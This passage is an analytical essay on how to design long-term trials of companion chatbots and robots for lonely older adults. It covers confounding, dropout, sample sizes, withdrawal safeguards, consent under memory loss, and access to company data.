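Lonelier people may use a companion chatbot more, so a helpful chatbot can look harmful when researchers compare heavy with light users. Use may also affect loneliness, which can then affect later use.

The people around a user respond as well. *Developmental trajectories of loneliness and social support in older adults* found that lonelier people went on to have less support, and that people with more support were less lonely a year later. One explanation is that lonely people come to expect little of others and so put less into their relationships. If loneliness and support affect each other in this way, a chatbot that slightly lifted a user's spirits could make her easier company, bring her more visits and leave her much less lonely a year later. A chatbot that led her to skip a few calls could instead leave her with less support and make her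 lonelier over time.

Because companion use and loneliness affect each other, the usual remedy of comparing people who were equally lonely beforehand also fails. Suppose heavy use in spring makes a woman less lonely by June, and she then uses the companion less in summer because she is less lonely. To estimate how the whole year's use affected her loneliness in December, researchers have to adjust for June loneliness, because it influenced both her summer use and her December score. But the spring conversations helped her by easing her June loneliness, so adjusting for it removes that benefit from the estimate. An ordinary regression therefore gives a wrong answer whether or not it adjusts for June loneliness. Cross-lagged analyses, which estimate the effects from one survey to the next, can in principle capture the whole sequence, but only if nothing unmeasured affects both use and loneliness.

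### A companion and a control group that change

Unlike a drug, a chatbot may change during a trial. ElliQ's software changes every three to four weeks, so a year-long study would test between 13 and 17 versions of it. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's records, so they could not find out whether the company changed its models or moderation rules during their study. If it did, some of what they measured may be the effect of those changes.

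Even a small change can matter to a user. About halfway through their study, Nagata and colleagues replaced their customised RoBoHoN with the shop version, which looked identical and had similar conversations. One woman was confused because the counter of days since she had first switched it on had reset, but the others noticed no difference. After the swap, the researchers could no longer record usage, for technical and privacy reasons.

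Meanwhile, people in the control group can get a companion of their own. In a four-week trial few will, but 39.3% of the Guangzhou respondents had used AI for company in the previous three months. The difference a trial measures is roughly:

measured difference = true effect × (share using a companion in the companion group − share using one in the control group)

If a companion lowers loneliness by 3 points, everyone in the companion group uses it, and 39% of the control group use something equally effective, the trial will find a difference of about 1.8 points. Detecting that takes about 2.7 times as many participants as detecting the full 3 points. People also stop using companions, and a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered the second survey had done so within the year. If a quarter of the companion group stopped as well, the measured difference would shrink to 1.1 points, and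 the trial would need nearly eight times as many participants as it would to detect 3 points.

### Why minutes of use mislead

To study a cumulative effect, researchers need to know how much each person has used the companion. Total minutes, which companies already collect, are a poor measure because the same total can describe very different histories. Ten minutes a day for a year and an hour a day for two months both come to about 60 hours, but the first might be a settled routine, while the second might be an enthusiasm that ended in boredom or heavy use during a bad winter. Totals also leave out the time of day. Half an hour at three in the morning takes no time away from other people, while half an hour on a Tuesday afternoon may make a man miss his card game.

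A long study can also involve very little use of the product. The review of robots for people with memory problems lists an 18-month comparison of Paro, the robotic seal, with a stuffed lion, and describes the exposure as individual 15-minute sessions every three to six months. That would be three to six sessions, or at most an hour and a half with the seal.

Zubatiy and colleagues spent years counting older people's interactions with smart speakers before they decided that the counts were misleading. Some of the heaviest users were dissatisfied, because they were repeating commands that the speaker kept failing to understand. With the team's current assistant, Robin, which runs on an LLM, low counts can be misleading instead. Robin checks in twice a day with the weather, reminders and community events, and one participant asked during set-up whether she had to do anything or whether it would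 "just work". If a resident hears all she needs and does not reply, no use is recorded, just as when she is out of the room.

A more useful record would list each conversation separately, with its date, its length and who began it. It would note whether the user answered, declined or was absent, and how much of the conversation was spent clearing up misunderstandings. *Beyond Companionship* (2025), which is about robotic pets that connect older people with relatives, recommends recording missed and refused contacts, breakdowns, maintenance work, and changes in privacy settings. It also suggests tracking how the device's meaning to its owner changes as the novelty fades. The record should include the software version and any other chatbots the person uses, since one product's logs will not show use of the others.

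Logs cannot show why someone had a conversation or what they would otherwise have been doing, so researchers have to ask. Zubatiy and colleagues have replaced their end-of-study interviews with weekly ones, which should catch a change of habit before people forget when it began. The most useful questions would be what the person talked to the companion about in the past few days and whether they would have told someone else if the companion had not been there.

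Researchers would learn more from recording conversations than from counting messages, but users would lose some privacy. Murayama and Takase did not analyse what people said to the Tokyo robot, to protect users' personal information, and instead measured exposure by the number of messages exchanged. Sorting conversations automatically into broad topics and then deleting the words might be a reasonable compromise, if users agreed.

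The questions also have to stay the same. At the start of their study, Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users to choose one main reason for using the app. A year later they asked users to rate several reasons separately, because they had found that people's reasons overlapped. The new question was better, but it made the two sets of answers hard to compare.

Companies also like to track minutes of use because time spent measures a product's success. Zhang and colleagues point out that minutes could also rise because the product was displacing human company. A doll that prompted its owner to go to lunch at the community centre would lose an hour of use, which a company tracking minutes might count as a failure.

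### Harms that studies seldom measure

Most studies of older users measure loneliness and depression, so they can detect harm only if it raises those scores. Several plausible harms would not, or not for a long time:

- **Emotional dependence.** Of the studies of older people described here, only the Guangzhou survey asked whether users found it hard to stop or were unsettled when the app was unavailable.
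- **Withdrawal from people.** The Tokyo trial counted social contacts, but few other studies did, and four weeks is too short for a friendship to lapse.
- **Distress when the service ends.** Four of the five women with RoBoHoN wanted to keep it. One had made it a cushion, and another kept a cooling pack beside it after it remarked on the heat. Nagata and colleagues warn that removing a robot can upset users this attached, and they want studies to plan for it.
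- **Financial loss.** A private ElliQ customer pays $970 in the first year, and a person who finds it hard to stop using a companion will presumably find it hard to cancel the subscription. Loneliness and depression questionnaires do not ask about money.
- **Loss of privacy.** RoBoHoN sends recorded speech through its maker's servers to outside companies that convert it to text. One of the women sometimes felt watched.

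Cognitive illness adds other risks. One of the women with psychosis believed that an imaginary animal was persecuting her, and she sometimes blamed it when the robot misheard her or fell silent. Her delusions did not otherwise involve the robot. A satisfaction survey would have recorded only that she wanted to keep it.

Satake and colleagues write that none of the studies in their review reported worsening symptoms. This is weak evidence that companions are safe, because it means only that no study's average got worse. The typical study had 18 users. If one of them had become lonelier by 20 points, the group's average would have risen by only 1.1 points, and an average fall of 3.5 points among the rest would have hidden that rise. A study that small could also miss a harm entirely. If a companion made one user in 20 much lonelier, there would be a 40% chance that nobody in a group of 18 was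 affected.

Weaknesses such as regression to the mean and dropout among dissatisfied users can hide harm as well as inflate the benefit measured in before-and-after studies. None of the studies lasted more than four months, so harm that builds up slowly had little time to appear.

Even a better study could find a good average effect while a minority of users were harmed. In Tokyo, individual changes in loneliness varied more with the robot (a standard deviation of 6.3) than without it (4.7). If the extra variation came from real differences in how people responded, the robot's effect would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 around its average of −3.1 (less loneliness), and roughly 23% of users would have become lonelier because of it. Chance could have produced the extra variation in groups of 34, so 23% is not an estimate of harm, but the trial's favourable average does not rule out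 harm on that scale.

In the longer RoBoHoN study, the five women's average depression score worsened from 2.4 to 4.0 over 18 months, while their average loneliness fell. Most of the rise in depression came from one woman, who had kidney disease, and nobody can tell whether the robot contributed to the rise, had no effect or kept it from being larger.

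## Study designs that could settle the long-term question

Asking whether a companion chatbot still helps after a year raises several questions. An agency wants to know whether lonely people do better with a chatbot than without one, and whether a human caller would help them more. A daughter may want to know whether her mother will ring her less often. No single study can answer all of these well. The most ambitious option is a year-long randomised trial, whose cost depends mostly on how many people the researchers must recruit.

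### How many people a year-long trial needs

Suppose researchers want to detect an effect as large as the one in Tokyo, 3.1 points on the 20-item UCLA scale, and scores have a standard deviation of 10. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² = 2 × 7.84 × (10 ÷ 3.1)² ≈ 164

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the study's power). If 30% of participants drop out, the researchers have to recruit about 235 people in each group (164 ÷ 0.7).

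The trials run so far with older people are much smaller or shorter. The closest in length is a six-month trial, *AI companion and the mental health of the elderly*, which Huang, Qie and Sun registered in December 2025. They planned to recruit about 400 older people in rural Jiangsu, China, and encourage half of them to talk freely with an AI companion at least once a day.

| Trial | People per group | Time with the companion |
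|---|---|---|
| Needed for a 3.1-point effect | 164, or 235 with 30% dropout | 12 months |
| Tokyo robot | 36 and 37 | 4 weeks |
| ElliQ | about 27 | 8 weeks |
| South Korean care calls | up to 200 | 12 weeks |
| Jiangsu companion | 200 planned | 6 months |

The largest trial that Gou and colleagues pooled had only 142 people. The Korean trial may be large enough for a 12-week study. The ISRCTN registry lists 400 participants, but care workers also took part, so the number of older people may be lower. The trial ended in March 2026, and its registry entry lists no results and no measurement after the calls stop.

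The Jiangsu trial is weaker than its numbers suggest because the researchers randomise whole villages. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so 40 people from one village tell researchers less than 40 people from 40 villages. The usual correction divides the sample by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (people per village − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between villages. If ρ is 0.028, a figure used in planning a Hong Kong trial, and each village supplies 40 people, the design effect is about 2.1, so the 400 people would provide about as much information as 190 people randomised individually. Huang and colleagues' registry entry does not give the number of villages. They chose to randomise villages partly to measure spillovers (effects on people around the users), which a trial that randomises individuals can easily miss.

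Allowing for 30% dropout may be optimistic. In a year, HEAL-HOA, the Hong Kong trial of telephone calls, lost 60.7% of its participants, and Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of the Character.AI users they had surveyed. At HEAL-HOA's dropout rate, researchers would need to recruit almost 420 people per group to finish with 164.

Researchers can recover much of the statistical power lost to dropout by adjusting for each person's starting score. This reduces the number of people needed by a factor of 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the first and last scores. With the one-year correlation of 0.73 found for the UCLA scale, the number needed per group falls from 164 to about 77. A trial that recruited 235 people per group could then lose two-thirds of them and still have 80% power. However, the correlation is probably lower among people chosen for being lonely, and adjustment does not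 help if those who drop out were doing badly.

Testing whether chatbots displace human contact takes a larger sample than testing their effect on loneliness. Based on the Tokyo figures, a trial would need about 210 people per group to detect the loss of one family or social contact a week, or 300 allowing for 30% dropout. A trial that tests both outcomes should plan for the larger sample.

### A companion, a human caller or neither

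The most informative year-long trial would assign one group to a companion chatbot, another to regular calls from a person, and a third to its usual services. Comparing the chatbot with usual services would show whether it helps at all, and comparing it with the calls would show whether a person helps much more. The trial would also show what friendly calls achieve by themselves, which HEAL-HOA could not show.

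Researchers would have to specify what the callers say, as *Nurse-led pathways for loneliness and social isolation in older adults* recommends. Friendly conversation is the fairest comparison with most companion chatbots, though a trial with more money could add calls that help people plan activities. Researchers cannot give the two groups equal contact time, because a chatbot is available at any hour and that availability is part of what an agency would be buying.

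Calling 235 people for half an hour every week for a year would take 6,110 hours. At $15.43 an hour, the median for American care workers, wages would be about $94,000. Volunteers cost less, but some drop out. In HEAL-HOA, 148 of the 185 people who were to make calls did so. ElliQ would cost about $228,000 for 235 people at its private price of $970 each for the first year, while a companion that works over an ordinary telephone should cost much less. Elizabeth Broadbent told Demaitre that academics like her cannot afford to give robots to 200 people without a big grant, since even the Paro seal costs $3,000 to $5,000.

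Interviews may be the largest expense apart from the research team's pay. Questioning three groups of 235 people six times each would take 4,230 interviews, or $423,000 if a home visit costs $100. That would bring the trial to about $745,000 before paying the research team, roughly half of what New York spent on its robots.

Even this trial could not show that a companion chatbot is as good as a human caller. Researchers would need about 1,570 people per group to detect a true difference of one point between them. A result of "no significant difference" with 235 per group would not rule out the caller being two points better, but companies would be tempted to advertise it as evidence that the two are equally good.

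Keeping the third group in the study for a year is also hard. Promising its members a companion at the end gives them a reason to stay, but it may also make them feel that they are missing out, as some may have in the Pepper trial. Others will start using a chatbot on their own. If they do so at the Guangzhou rate, the study would need about 440 people per group instead of 164. Researchers cannot forbid chatbot use for a year, but they can ask about it at every interview and report how common it was.

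### A model for the length

A Hong Kong trial that doesn't involve a chatbot shows that a four-year study can be planned and funded. *Connecting older adults through multi-level programmes for alleviating loneliness in Hong Kong* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for the trial, COMPASS-HOA, which runs from June 2025 to May 2029. The researchers plan to enrol 1,344 people aged 65 or over who are lonely and poor and live in 32 public housing estates.

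The four groups differ in how much help they get. One gets eight weekly hour-long calls about thoughts, feelings and mindfulness, followed by short weekly calls to keep the skills fresh. Another gets the same eight calls, then eight more about building relationships and joining groups. A third gets all 16 calls and four neighbourhood events. The control group gets a monthly message on subjects such as diet, falls and fraud. The help lasts six months. Interviewers who don't know which group each person is in question everyone in person at the start, after two, four and six months, and 12 and 24 months after the help ends.

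A trial of companion chatbots could copy this schedule and the monthly messages, which give the control group something without giving it company. It could also copy the quality checks, in which supervisors review at least 20% of the sessions. Estates in different groups are at least five kilometres apart so that neighbours do not pass on what they learn. A trial of a talking robot would have the same reason to separate its groups, because people show robots to their friends.

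The COMPASS-HOA plan has two weak points. It assumes that 15% of participants will drop out over 24 months, but HEAL-HOA, which shares several of its researchers and recruited similar people, lost 60.7% in 12 months. If COMPASS-HOA loses the same share, each group will shrink from 336 people to about 132. The team also randomises estates, with an average of 42 participants each. At ρ = 0.028 the design effect is about 2.1, so even the full 336 provide as much statistical information as about 156 people randomised individually, which is close to the 164 in the worked example.

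### Letting areas draw lots for a start date

A public agency that already plans to hand out companions can measure their effects with a stepped-wedge trial, in which areas receive them in random order. New York took well over a year to place its ElliQ robots, so some counties and clients had to wait. If the state had drawn lots to decide which counties went first, the waiting counties would have been a control group at almost no extra cost. Such a trial measures what agencies care about most, which is how the programme affects clients when staff run it under ordinary conditions, including the visits, the broken Wi-Fi and the robots left in cupboards.

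Suppose 24 counties take part and six start offering a companion chatbot every four months. Staff sign up clients in all 24 counties before anyone knows the order, and question them every four months. By month 12, just before the last six counties start, clients in the first six have had the chatbot for a year. Comparing these two groups gives the one-year effect, and both have been through the same winter. The counties in between show the effect after four and eight months.

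Adding counties increases statistical power more than adding clients in each county. With ρ at 0.028, questioning 40 people in each of six counties gives about as much power as randomising 115 people individually, and doubling that to 80 per county raises the equivalent to only about 150. Once the last counties start, no one is left to compare with, so the design cannot show effects much beyond the length of the rollout. A four-month rollout, for example, cannot show the effects of a year of use.

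The design can also fail for political reasons, because officials may want to begin where need is greatest or where a mayor has asked for the robots. They could group counties by need and draw lots within each group, so that the neediest still go first. Some clients in late counties may buy their own device, and others will die before their turn. Researchers should keep everyone who signed up in the analysis, including people who later refuse the robot. Otherwise, the analysis could exclude unwilling clients in early counties but include them in late ones.

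### Taking the companion away

A trial of new users provides little evidence about someone who has talked to a companion every evening for a year. Researchers can instead recruit existing users and randomly assign some of them to stop for a few weeks. Comparing the two groups shows whether continued use still helps and what happens when a service ends.

Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks. The control group gave it up for a single day, partly so that both groups would feel they were in the same study. People in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and people in the control group $5.71, which may help explain why more of the control group dropped out. Paying both groups the same would be fairer but would cost more. Of the 7,900 people screened, 2,895 were willing to stop for the money. The people most attached to a companion chatbot are presumably the least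 willing, so a withdrawal trial will tend to miss them.

The result is also easy to misread as evidence of long-term benefit. The hypothetical woman in the previous section became lonelier over a year, with her score rising from 45 to 49, because her children had stopped ringing. If researchers now remove her companion for a month, her children will probably not start ringing again, and she may score 52. The trial would correctly find that she is three points less lonely with the companion than without it, but it would not show that she might have been better off if she had never started using it. To find that out, researchers need a control group set up before the first conversation.

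If a study takes the chatbot away from long-term users, its findings apply only to people who kept using it, because those who found it useless will already have stopped. Participants may also feel a temporary sense of loss in the first days without it, so researchers should question them after one week and again after four.

Withdrawal can hurt, so it needs safeguards. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of how users respond when AI companions are disrupted, traces the possible harm to the relationships people have formed, which for some involve psychological dependence. A reasonable set of rules for older people would be:

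- Exclude anyone who is recently bereaved, has suicidal thoughts or scores high on dependence.
- Tell participants the dates in advance, and tell them again on the day.
- Switch off conversation but leave medication reminders and emergency calls working.
- Have a person ring after two days and then every week.
- Give the companion back at once, with its memory of earlier conversations intact, to anyone who asks.

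Excluding dependent users from a withdrawal trial protects them, but the trial will then underestimate how much withdrawal hurts. I think excluding them is still right, because researchers can study dependent users when a service closes for other reasons, if they have a questionnaire ready.

 The weekly calls from staff will also soften the blow, so the control group should get them too.

### Daily questions and single prompts

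Questionnaires given months apart miss what happens in between. Researchers can add bursts of daily questions, for example two weeks every three months, with the same few questions each evening. Participants might rate their loneliness from 0 to 10 and report whom they spoke to and whether they told the chatbot something they would otherwise have told a person. Five bursts in a year, including one at the start, give up to 70 evenings of answers per person.

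Averaging repeated ratings reduces noise. If a woman's evening ratings vary around her usual level with a standard deviation of 2, the average of 14 evenings has a typical error of about 0.5, provided one evening's mood does not carry over much to the next. Daily answers can also reveal a trend that a single survey at the end would miss. Zhao and colleagues sent eleven daily surveys during their experiment and found that the gap between the groups in time spent socialising widened by 0.024 standard deviations a day, or about 0.3 over two weeks.

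Answers to daily questions cannot show what caused what. A woman may talk to her companion more on days when nobody rings, so heavier use would go with fewer calls even if the companion had no effect on how often people ring her. Some people will tire of the questions, and anyone with poor eyesight or shaky hands will need a telephone version. The companion should not ask the questions, although ElliQ did in its maker's survey. An evening call from a friendly person would also be company, so an automated call answered by keypad is probably best.

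Researchers can test whether a companion's suggestions affect family contact by randomising what it says each day. Every afternoon, the software could choose with equal probability between suggesting "call your daughter today" and making a neutral remark about the weather. Researchers would then compare the share of days with a call after each. This design, called a micro-randomised trial, needs few people because each of them supplies many days of data.

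If a prompt raised the share of days on which a participant rings a relative from 20% to 24%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 3,360 days of data, half with the prompt and half without. Forty people would provide these in 12 weeks. This calculation treats days as independent, which is only roughly true, so 60 people would be safer.

The Korean care calls draw their questions at random, so they already include some unplanned randomization. One of the eight topics is social interaction. If the software draws two questions on average, a quarter of the calls include that topic, or about 1,200 calls for 200 people with 24 calls each. If researchers had also recorded whether people contacted anyone the next day, they could have tested whether raising the subject affects contact. The registry entry does not list such a record.

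A prompt may only move a call from Sunday to Wednesday, so researchers should also count calls over the whole week. Prompts may also work in the first month and annoy people in the sixth. According to the University of New Hampshire, one man in its project testing dementia-care robots at home felt that a reminder to do something he could already do was affecting his independence. Staff also need to check the family details before the software mentions a daughter, since she may be estranged or dead. The design measures the effect of one prompt on one day, so only a trial that switches the prompts on for a random half of users all year could show whether they leave a family closer.

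### Questions in national ageing surveys

Researchers in several countries have surveyed large samples of older people every couple of years for decades, asking about health, money, family and often loneliness. Adding a few questions about companion chatbots would show how many people use them, who those users are and what their lives were like before they started. Trials can't show this because they recruit volunteers.

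Such surveys do add new subjects. The English Longitudinal Study of Ageing (ELSA) completed over 7,000 interviews between October 2023 and October 2024, and Gateway to Global Aging Data (2026) reports that this wave had new questions on vaccination, spending and travel. Fieldwork for the following wave is dated 2025/2026, according to NatCen's *ELSA 50+ Health and Life Wave 12 Showcards* (2025). In the United States, the Health and Retirement Study invited researchers to propose experimental modules for its 2026 wave, according to its *News and Events* page.

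The US National Center for Health Statistics' *Rapid Surveys System Round 8 Questionnaire* already includes questions on using an AI chatbot or companion for emotional support and on the time people spend with it. It focuses on suicide and seeking help, so it would miss people who only want everyday conversation, such as a chat about football. The definition that Chen and colleagues used in Guangzhou suits older users better. I would add questions about the type of device, whether someone else set it up and when the person started using the chatbot.

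The cost is small, since the interviewers are visiting anyway. The main limitation, as in the Guangzhou survey, is that people choose for themselves whether to use a companion. Researchers can use years of earlier answers to compare a new user with a non-user whose loneliness had been following the same course, but they cannot rule out that something between interviews, such as a fall or a bereavement, led to both the companion use and the loneliness. There will also be few users at first. If 2% of 7,000 people use a companion, that is 140 users, too few to compare robots with phone callers and apps.

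### Enrolling parent and child together

Either the older person or their relatives may reduce contact once a chatbot is in use, so a study of family contact should recruit both. Researchers would enrol each older person with an adult child who lives elsewhere, and randomise the pair as a unit. The two would answer the same questions separately, without seeing each other's answers. If a mother reports four calls a month and her son reports eight, the disagreement is itself a finding, and the average is usually a better estimate than either count.

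The ElliQ trial registered by Baycrest partly did this. Relatives or friends who cared for a user could join, send messages through the robot for two months and describe in an interview how it had affected the user's loneliness and ways of keeping in touch. But the registry entry describes their part as exploratory and does not include a count of contacts from both sides. Recruitment also relied on the older person passing the researchers' details to the relative, which favours families who talk.

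A larger trial could also use the pairs to test weekly reports to relatives. With 300 pairs per group, it would compare 150 families who get reports with 150 who do not. That is too few to detect the loss of a weekly call, but enough to detect a larger change.

Recruiting pairs is slower than recruiting individuals, and it excludes people who have no children or whose children won't take part. These are often the people agencies most want to give a companion chatbot. Researchers could let them join without a partner, as Baycrest did, and analyse them separately. Asking children every month how often they ring their parent may also prompt them to ring more in both groups, which would make any displacement of family contact harder to detect.

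### A minimum set of outcomes

Trials would be easier to compare if they all measured a few of the same things at the same times. The following set has about 50 questions for the older person, and most people could answer them in half an hour.

| Outcome | Measure | Who answers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 20-item UCLA scale | Older person | Start; 1, 3, 6 and 12 months; 3 months after removal |
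| Isolation | LSNS-6, not counting AI | Older person | Start; 6 and 12 months; 3 months after removal |
| Family contact | Visits, calls and messages in the past week, and who began each | Older person and relative, separately | Same times as loneliness |
| Emotional dependence | Trouble stopping; distress when the companion is unavailable | Older person | 1, 3, 6 and 12 months; 1 week after removal |
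| Depression | 15-item depression questionnaire | Older person | Same times as loneliness |

The one-month interview allows comparison with the Tokyo trial. The three-month interview addresses a question from Walter Boot, a psychologist at Weill Cornell Medicine who studies ageing. He told Fortune (2025) that people may feel better because a new device is fun, "but what happens after three months?" By the twelve-month interview, everyone will have been through the same seasons and holidays. People with human callers should answer the dependence questions about their caller, which would show whether losing a friendly phone service is as upsetting as losing a chatbot.

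Researchers could measure the effect of removing the companion by randomising the companion group again at 12 months. Half would hand the companion back for three months and half would keep it. If 164 people remained, each half would have 82, enough to detect a difference of about 4.4 points. The study would have the same safeguards as any withdrawal trial, and everyone could choose to have the companion afterwards.

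### Deaths and moves into care

Researchers need to decide before the trial how their analysis will handle participants who die or move into care, because once they have the data they will be able to see which method gives the most favorable result.

Moves into care are easier to handle. Researchers should keep asking people the same questions after they move into a care home, and keep them in their original group. In the earlier example of a companion that only seemed to do harm, both groups would have averaged 44.6 if the people who moved had still been questioned and moving had not changed anyone's score. The number of moves is also an outcome, and it matters more to many families than a few points on a loneliness scale.

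A person who has died has no loneliness score, so the analysis should not estimate one. Many trials use a mixed model, which estimates each person's scores over time from the answers they gave and in effect continues them after the person stops answering. If a woman scores 44, 46 and 48 and dies in the eighth month, the model treats her as if she had scored perhaps 52 at the end of the year. The COMPASS-HOA plan uses such a model, assumes that missing answers can be predicted from the ones people gave, and gives no method for handling deaths.

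One alternative is to average each person's scores over the time she was alive, which gives 46 for this woman. This average describes loneliness that people actually experienced, but if a companion helped frail people live longer, their lonely last months would count against the companion. Another is to compare every person in one group with every person in the other, ranking survivors above people who died and less lonely survivors above lonelier ones. This treats death as worse than any amount of loneliness, which not everyone would accept. I would make the average while alive the main result, publish the number of deaths in each group beside it, and use the ranking as a check.

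A different check is needed for people who stop answering. Tang and colleagues report that HEAL-HOA's researchers tested whether scores had been changing differently among people who left at different times, and found no significant sign of it. This is only partly reassuring, because the test uses scores from before people left.

A stricter check is to calculate how much lonelier than the model assumes the people who left the companion group would have to be to overturn the result. In the worked example, 164 people per group finish and the effect is 3.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 5.3. If the 30% who left the companion group were just over 3 points lonelier than the model assumes, and those who left the control group were as expected, the effect would shrink by 0.9 points and stop being significant. Readers can then judge whether a 3-point error is likely. I think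 it is for people who left because they disliked the companion.

### Consent when memory fails

In a year-long study of people in their eighties, some who understood the study when they joined will no longer understand it by the end. Excluding people who already have dementia leaves out many of the people companies and care homes want these chatbots to serve. *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* describes 80 people with dementia who received Naver's check-in calls for 31 weeks. Their depression scores fell and their memory scores rose, but the study had no control group, so the calls may not have been the cause. The study still shows that people with dementia can take part for more than half a year.

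Baycrest's trial used a teach-back, in which people have to answer questions about what they are agreeing to, and allowed a substitute decision maker to consent for those who could not. For a longer study, I would ask everyone at the start whether they would want to continue, stop or let a named person decide if their memory failed, and I would repeat the teach-back at every interview. If a participant turns the robot to the wall or says she wants it gone, her use of it should end, regardless of what she signed or what her son prefers.

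A participant with memory loss may forget that the companion is a machine or that it records her. Researchers should renew consent to recording more often than consent to the study, and be ready to delete recordings made after she stopped understanding this. People with memory loss should not take part in random withdrawal, since they may not remember why the companion was taken away.

### Companies and their data

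Researchers often depend on the company whose product they are testing. A security company paid for the Tokyo trial, and ElliQ's maker ran the survey of ElliQ users. Publicly funded trials are not always independent of the company either. Storii, which sells a telephone service that records older people's memories, won a $1.7 million grant from the US National Institute on Aging for a clinical trial of its own service, with support from the University of Connecticut.

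A trial whose sponsor has a stake in the result is better than no trial, and small companies may have no other way to pay for one. The risk of bias is smaller if the researchers register their outcomes in advance, employ the interviewers and the statistician themselves, and have a contract that lets them publish without the company's approval. Buying the devices at the normal price also helps. The Korean trial of care calls is publicly funded and led by a university, although the calls run on a telecom company's platform.

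Usage logs are harder to get without the company's help. Zhao and colleagues asked participants to share their own ChatGPT records, and 326 of the 442 people who answered the final survey agreed. That is a good rate, but people who share may differ from those who refuse, and an 85-year-old might need help downloading the records. A voice assistant may not let users download them.

Senators Mark Kelly and Kirsten Gillibrand asked nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, whether they give independent researchers data or tools to study effects on older people (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly, Gillibrand Press AI Companies to Strengthen Protections for Seniors*). Public agencies have more leverage than senators writing letters because they buy the products. A state that orders 900 robots can require in the contract that researchers get the conversation records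 described earlier, without the words people said, for every user who consents.

### What is planned, and what reviewers want

Gou and colleagues want further high-quality trials, and *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* calls for larger samples, longer programmes and more frequent interaction. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes dependence and displacement as documented in some groups of users, but notes that nobody has measured how much chatbots cause them across a whole population. Murayama and Takase want trials to test whether people with less frequent social contact benefit more. If the two groups are equal in size, detecting a 3.1-point difference between their effects takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

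The longest newly announced study of a companion with older people is observational. In May 2026, UC Davis (2026) began following up to 25 residents with memory loss in a California care home for a year as they live with Abi, a humanoid robot that talks, sings and plays games. The researchers observe everyday care and talk to staff and families. Roschelle Fritz, who leads the study, wants to know what happens once the novelty fades and how staff routines change. Because it has no control group and so few residents, the study cannot show whether Abi reduces their loneliness, but it may show which harms and habits a larger trial should measure.

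The main proposal for public funding in the United States would pay for a study but not a trial. The U.S. Senate's *Aging with Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have the National Institute on Aging commission the study from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. It would cover companionship, overreliance and whether AI systems "supplement or substitute for human interaction or support", and would cost up to $2 million. The bill went to committee when senators introduced it in June 2026, according to the U.S. Senate record.

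The Academies would produce a consensus study, in which a panel of experts weighs existing evidence. The bill requires the report to reach Congress within a year of the bill becoming law and allows up to 60 days to seek a contract. The panel could therefore use results from a 12-month trial only if the trial were well under way before the bill passed.
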